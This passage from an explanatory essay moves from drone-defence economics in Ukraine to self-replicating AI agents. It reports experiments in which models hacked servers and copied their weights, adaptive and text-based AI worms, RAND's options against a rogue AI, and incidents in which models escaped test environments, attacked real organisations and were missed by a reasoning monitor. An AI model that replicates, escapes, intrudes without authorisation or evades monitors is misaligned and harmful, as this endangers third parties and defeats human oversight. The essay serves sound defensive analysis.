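| Interceptor drone against a Shahed | $5,000 | 60% | $35,000 | 0.24 |
| Patriot against a Shahed | $3 million | 100% (assumed) | $35,000 | 86 |
| New missile against a jet drone | $25,000 | 60% (assumed) | $100,000 | 0.42 |
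| AIM-9X against a jet drone | $500,000 | 100% (assumed) | $100,000 | 5 |

By this rule, Ukraine can afford to spend about $15,500 on stopping each Shahed. Interceptor drones cost about half that amount per kill, and a Patriot costs almost 200 times that amount. The new missiles would be only just affordable if they hit Shaheds as often as interceptor drones do, but nobody has yet shown this at scale.

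The inputs are rough. SIPRI counts military aid in the donor's spending, so 0.44 understates Ukraine's position, and neither country spends its whole budget on drones or on stopping them. Estimates of a Shahed's cost range from $20,000 to $70,000, according to UNITED24 Media. At $20,000, the interceptor's ratio rises to 0.42, which is still affordable. But Russia also sends decoys, and if a decoy costs $10,000, shooting it down with a $5,000 interceptor gives a ratio of 0.83. Software that can tell decoys from armed drones therefore saves defenders a lot of money, even if it doesn't improve their aim.

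The condition also leaves out the damage. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* works out the attacker's cost per target struck by dividing the price of a drone by the share that reach their targets. With Shaheds at $35,000 and a tenth getting through, each target struck cost Russia about $350,000.

The same calculation explains why Russia switched to jet drones, even though each one costs more to build. At Mediafax's prices and a 95% interception rate, Russia had to spend $1.4 million on ordinary drones for each one that got through the defences. With jets, it spent about $220,000 in September and would spend $500,000 at the December interception rate.

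Drones harm the economy even when they hit nothing, because air-raid alerts close businesses. Ukraine's economy minister, quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026), estimates that this costs the economy $45 million an hour.

### Better software against greater numbers

One argument that software will favour the defence starts with the interceptor's easier job. An interceptor carries a small charge a short distance, while the drone it targets has to carry a heavy one for hundreds of kilometres, so the interceptor can stay cheaper. Better software can then be copied to every interceptor at almost no extra cost, which raises p without raising d.

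Software may also let slow interceptors stop fast drones. The fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reach 300 to 400 km/h, so they cannot catch a Geran-4 from behind. They could meet it head-on, but at a combined speed of 850 km/h, a pilot who first sees the drone a kilometre away has about four seconds to line up. A computer that calculates the flight path in advance could do better. A deputy commander of Ukraine's air force told The Straits Times that both automated and manually piloted interceptors had already intercepted drones head-on, and called this the future of air defence.

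The argument that the attacker has the advantage starts with numbers. The Snake Island Institute holds that an attacker will almost always be able to send more than the defender can afford to stop. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* says that Russia has often accepted losing more than 75% of its drones to wear the defences down. The attacker also chooses the time and place, so a defender with plenty of interceptors may not have them where the next wave arrives. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were building up to 1,000 interceptors a day, according to Just Security, or about four for each drone that Russia launched in May.

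Software also improves attacking drones. An interceptor commander told The Straits Times that Russia is refining onboard systems that detect an approaching object and automatically speed up the drone.

Better software helps defenders less when drones outnumber interceptors. In a simplified example, a city has 500 interceptors ready, each able to make one attempt with a 60% chance of success. Against a wave of 250 drones, the defenders can make two attempts at each drone, and about 40 get through. If better software raises the success rate to 90%, only two or three get through, a reduction of about 94%. Against a wave of 750, the same improvement reduces the number that get through by only a third, from 450 to 300, because the defenders run out of interceptors.

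The advantage therefore goes to whoever combines good software with enough hardware, and neither argument shows who that will be. An attacker who faces better software has a strong reason to send bigger waves. The defence has so far recovered from each of Russia's changes, but recovering took months, and people died during that time. The United Nations counted 95% more civilian deaths in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Kyiv Independent.

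Zagorodnyuk thinks that drones currently favour the defence on the ground, because they quickly spot and strike troops who gather or move in the open. At long range they help the attacker, who can use them to burn a power station 500 kilometres behind the front.

### Where drones differ from replicators

Destroying a drone removes only that drone, whereas destroying a replicator early also prevents all its descendants. The number of drones Russia can launch next month depends on its factories and hardly at all on how many survived this month. More people die when defenders are slow to counter a new type of drone, but the delay does not multiply the number of drones, and a fixed defence can hold out indefinitely against a fixed rate of production.

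For three years, Ukraine's drone production grew as quickly as some living populations. But that growth depended on people supplying money, workers and imported parts, all of which an enemy can attack. Destroying production components remains the most effective short-term way to reduce the threat from Russia's ballistic missiles, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026). The same reasoning applies to drones, although intelligence officers told Ryan that Russia was moving factories out of Ukraine's reach.

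Dependence on foreign parts is another weak point. One study cited by CSIS linked over 80% of the critical circuit boards and guidance systems in Shaheds to Western suppliers, often through firms in other countries that evade sanctions. The Geran-4 uses Chinese jet engines. Sanctions have not stopped production, but SIPRI finds that rerouting some supply chains has raised Russia's procurement costs overall. Higher procurement costs increase *a* in the cost condition, so the defender can afford to spend more on each interception.

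Ukraine also found a way to hinder some Russian long-range drones without shooting at them. These drones relied on the Starlink satellite network to send live video to their pilots, and in February 2026 Ukraine succeeded in restricting that use. As with blocking Conficker's domain names, the effort required hardly depended on the number of machines. Hostile probes that carried their own instructions and mined their own materials would have no such dependency to exploit.

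Finally, the drone war could end by negotiation, unlike an outbreak of mirror bacteria, because both sides have governments that can stop the factories. Ukraine strikes Russian refineries and arms plants partly to bring Vladimir Putin to negotiate, although Ryan judged in late 2025 that no Ukrainian strategy had yet significantly changed Putin's aims. If the two governments agreed on a ceasefire, they could ground their drones the same day.

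## AI agents that copy themselves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, plans a task and carries it out by operating a computer. Unlike the drones in Ukraine, an agent that copied itself might need no human help to keep going. If it could break into machines and install itself there, it would spread like the Conficker worm, but it could also work out its own improvements. It is the only replicator in existence today that might come to think better than the people defending against it.

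### What each copy needs

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested whether agents could obtain what they need to spread. Each of these requirements limits their growth or leaves traces.

- Files. A copy needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), software to run them, and a "harness" that lets the model operate a computer. The largest model that copied itself in these experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times as much as Slammer. Sending that much over a gigabit connection takes 16 minutes and shows up in network records. The weights of the leading commercial models are also secret, so an agent running on one would first have to steal them.
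- Computing power. Each copy needs one or two graphics processors (GPUs) of a kind that few internet-facing servers have. An owner may notice that somebody else is using them.
- Access. To get into a machine, the agent needs a flaw or a password, and defenders can detect the scanning it does to find one.
- Money. An agent could rent GPUs, but payments leave a trail and the provider can close the account. The smaller models need a GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day.

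### From a threat model to working copies

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench split self-replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out, installing them on new computers and remaining on them, and tested these skills with 20 families of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet that threshold, because it has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. RepliBench tested the skills separately, so it could not show whether a model could combine them.

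Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could find a flaw in a web application, take over the server, copy a model and its harness there, and get the new copy to answer questions. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model instead.

| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copy produced |
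|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 48 | 33% |

Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36.

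In a further test, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a computer in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies spread from there to Finland and then India, using a different flaw each time. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time in the first step, so only 7% of all its runs produced a working copy. Refusals would slow a population of copies, because some descendants would refuse to continue. But the refusals were inconsistent, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

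The ability to replicate is also different from a tendency to do it. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute saw success on its replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but reported no spontaneous attempts. Models have tried to copy themselves in experiments designed to provoke it. In the near future, an outbreak is therefore more likely to start with a person who releases a self-copying agent on purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger extra safeguards, but both have since removed it.

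### How fast the copies could multiply

The chain across three continents averaged 54 minutes per copy. If every attempt takes that long and a third of them succeed, a copy makes another every 2.7 hours on average, which is τ in the exponential formula. Defenders would have to remove the average copy in less than 2.7 hours to shrink the population. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

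τ would be much longer outside the experiments, which gave each agent the address of a server with suitable GPUs, one simple flaw and no defences. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. If the search made each success take 100 times as long, τ would be about 11 days, close to the median detection time. The outcome of an outbreak could therefore depend on how rare suitable machines are, and they are becoming more common because GPUs are spreading and capable models are getting smaller.

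### Worms that work out a new attack for each machine

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built and tested a worm that does not need a GPU on every machine. Copies on computers without GPUs send their queries to copies on machines that have them. The worm examines each target and infers its likely weaknesses rather than using a fixed attack, and it tries again if the first attempt fails. The researchers ran it on an isolated network, left out features that would have hidden it, and published no details that would help someone rebuild it.

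The network had 33 machines, five of them designated as having GPUs. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm spread to an average of 20 machines. Only 44% of individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes in the code the model wrote, but other copies kept trying. When given public descriptions of flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended, the worm exploited them in 41 of 67 attempts. Repairing one flaw stops a conventional worm that relies on it, but this worm can look for another.

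The worm's weakness is that it spreads slowly. It needed about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, because each target took hundreds of queries to the language model, whereas Slammer reached most of its victims in ten minutes. Early growth was also roughly linear, at three or four machines a day. A repair team with a fixed capacity can keep up with linear growth, but the network was too small to show whether the worm would grow exponentially on a larger one.

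Guan and colleagues argue that defenders could not stop the worm by disabling any subset of the infected machines, because the remaining copies would share the work and reinfect the others. This seems too strong. If defenders isolated all the machines with GPUs, the other copies would have no model to use unless they could reach one elsewhere. The test also favoured the worm in some ways, because every machine had at least one flaw, none ran security software, and each could reach all the others. Dividing a network into sections would reduce the number of machines an outbreak could reach, however clever the worm was.

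*AgentWorm* (2026) describes a worm that needs even less, because it consists of text. An infected agent passes on instructions that cause the next agent to adopt them and pass them on. The worm doesn't have to move weights or find GPUs, since its victims already have access to a model. It can infect only AI agents, but more and more computers run them.

### Pulses, shutdowns and hunters

If copies had already spread around the world, governments would have to choose between using force and outwitting them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research institute RAND, compares three responses that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice. It covers only an AI that poses a catastrophic threat to people and to the US government.

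| Option | What it would need | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the ground | About 150 warheads to expose a tenth of the Earth's land to a strong pulse | Damage to power grids, telecommunications and computers, and perhaps a nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, or of the 12 organisations that run the root of the domain name system | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, infrastructure and armed forces |
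| Specialised AI that competes with the rogue AI or hunts it | Programs that can break into machines and hold their own against the rogue AI, ideally under human control | Computing power, and the risk of a second AI that nobody controls |

The pulse affects a whole area at once, so the AI could not overcome it just by making more copies there, but covering all land at the same strength would take about 1,500 warheads. The pulse might also fail to destroy the machines running the AI, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth, and Vermeer thinks large computing centres may be especially well shielded. Nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do without setting one off. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for the start of an attack. If the AI survived or restored itself from backups, people would have crippled their own ability to fight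 it.

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the agents from copying themselves, so it is closer to out-thinking them. Shutting down the domain name system looks the most practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could bypass the system by using numerical addresses instead of names. Cutting the physical connections would mean disconnecting more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a complete shutdown would leave existing copies running, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.

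Vermeer considers specialised AI highly speculative but relatively more likely to work. "Digital vermin" would copy itself onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power, while "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue copies and delete them. A hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI to compete with it, and the restrictions that keep the hunter under control could make it too weak.

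The defenders' main advantage would be a large supply of legal computing power. If they launched hunters on 100,000 GPUs at once, they would start with as many copies as a single self-copying agent could produce in 11.5τ. That is 31 hours at the laboratory rate and more than four months if τ is 11 days. This partly answers the objection that repair worms arrive too late if they start from one machine.

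Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on preventing such an outbreak and agree on responses beforehand. If governments know which machines are infected, cutting the power to a data centre would do less harm. They may also lose time working out who is attacking. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior US officials faced a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their key needs was to identify its source before settling on an international response.

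### Giving the defenders the stronger model first

Anthropic has tried to give defenders an advantage before any such outbreak. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair important software first.

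Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Outside experts checked most of a sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious. Of those checked, 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

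Repairs went much more slowly. By then, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that could repair their own code did better, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model. The number of people able to check and repair the code limited the pace, and a model that is better at finding flaws does not increase that number.

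By November the gap between findings and fixes had widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. Many reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

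The figure of 217 is certainly too low. Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws than that by May, and in September VulnCheck noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while the ledger showed 202. VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. The flaws may have been unimportant, or defenders may have closed them in time.

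It is also unclear how much stronger the model was. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls it a step up over earlier models and reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI could not tell whether the model was much better at finding flaws, because spending on the search had also risen sharply. Some of Glasswing's success may therefore be due more to that spending than to the model's ability.

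If the trend continued, other models would match Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws by about November, while thousands of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. A seven-month lead in intelligence is much less useful if the repairs take longer.

### Intrusions that nobody noticed

Defenders also have to notice an agent before they can out-think it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a commentary on the US congressman's website, describes the escaped models as roaming the internet unchecked for four days. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests.

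Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models attacked three real organisations during exercises in which they were supposed to break into fictional ones. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. None of the models copied itself or deliberately tried to escape, so the incidents were not outbreaks, but they show how well ordinary defences detect an AI intruder.

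The three incidents went largely unnoticed at first. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found it in July. In three months, a self-copying agent with a τ of 11 days would multiply about 3,000-fold. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. But once it knew what to look for, it had found the first three within two days, in a review of 141,006 test runs.

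Automatic defences were faster. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that was scanning new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems.

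A defensive AI can also make the same mistake as the AI it watches. Mythos 5 kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. In September Anthropic tested several monitors on records of the incidents. One type, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed this incident because it too accepted that reasoning. It would have caught the others, and newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Anthropic itself made a similar mistake in July, when it largely accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should have been more cautious.

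### If the agent is weaker than the defenders' best system

An agent built on a freely available model will usually be less capable than the defenders' best system. The defenders can use that system to find flaws before the agent does, recognise the agent's patterns of behaviour and design better filters. They also have legal access to the machines they protect, and can test countermeasures openly.

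These advantages help only if the defenders act faster than the agent spreads. Even a weak agent can exploit a well-known flaw that many owners have not patched, as Slammer did. The experimental worm took five days to infect half of a small network, which would be enough time for an automated defence to respond, but not for one that waits two weeks for a patch.

A weak agent may also become stronger. In some of Palisade's experiments, agents chose to download the model's weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine. An agent could use the same method to replace itself with a better model when one is released. The defenders' lead therefore depends partly on how soon models nearly as capable as their own are released publicly.

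### If the two are equal

If the agent runs on the same model as the defenders' best system, the defenders can study that model freely and use it to find the flaws the agent would exploit. Even when the two sides are equally intelligent, the outcome depends on how thoroughly the defenders repair those flaws, because the agent needs only one that they have missed. If a machine has ten exploitable flaws and the defenders repair each with a probability of 90%, the chance that none remains is only 35%. At 99%, it rises to 90%.

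A model can act differently each time it runs, so owning a copy of the opponent doesn't make it predictable either. In one incident, an internal Anthropic model stopped attacking after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran it from earlier points in the same record, it continued the attack in most cases. Defenders can estimate how often the agent will do something but cannot rely on every copy doing it.

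Defenders might be able to stop an AI agent by sending it a message, because it can read and change course, unlike a microbe or a simple worm. Claude Opus 4.7 proceeded much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, but Mythos 5 stood down only when the evidence that its target was real was unambiguous. A message that stopped every copy would take about the same effort for a million copies as for one. This approach would be least reliable against an agent deliberately trained to be hostile.

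If both sides use equally capable models, computing power matters more. If the defenders have a million GPUs and each copy of the agent uses one, a single copy needs 13.8τ to multiply enough to match them. That is 37 hours at the laboratory rate and about five months if τ is 11 days. The agent would also have to find a million suitable machines, many of which belong to large companies that monitor them. The defenders should therefore have the advantage early on, provided they detect the agent and use their computing power against it. But if all their systems run on one model, they may all miss the same attack. Using models from several developers would reduce that risk.

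### If the agent is more able

A superior agent would put the defenders in the position Drexler warned about, facing a machine that can out-think a whole society. They might hope to make up for weaker models by running more of them. Air and colleagues' results suggest that this can work if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, but not if it can't solve the problem at all. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 81%, so about 29 independent attempts by the older model would be as likely to produce at least one success as a single attempt by the newer one. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of its runs, so there is no way to tell how many more it would have needed.

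Vermeer's options would also be weaker against a more capable AI, which would be better at finding routes through a damaged internet, removing digital vermin and defeating hunters. But it would still need hardware and electricity. Switching off a data centre stops every copy inside, however intelligent, so force is most useful when the copies are still few and the defenders know where they are. A more capable agent would probably try to hide their locations.

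Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Such a system could come from the defenders' own side. Developers test their strongest models before release, sometimes without the usual safeguards, to measure the full danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the models in Anthropic's incidents were running without those safeguards. It reports the same of Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. A new model that escaped during such a test could be more capable than anything the people hunting it had yet learned to use.
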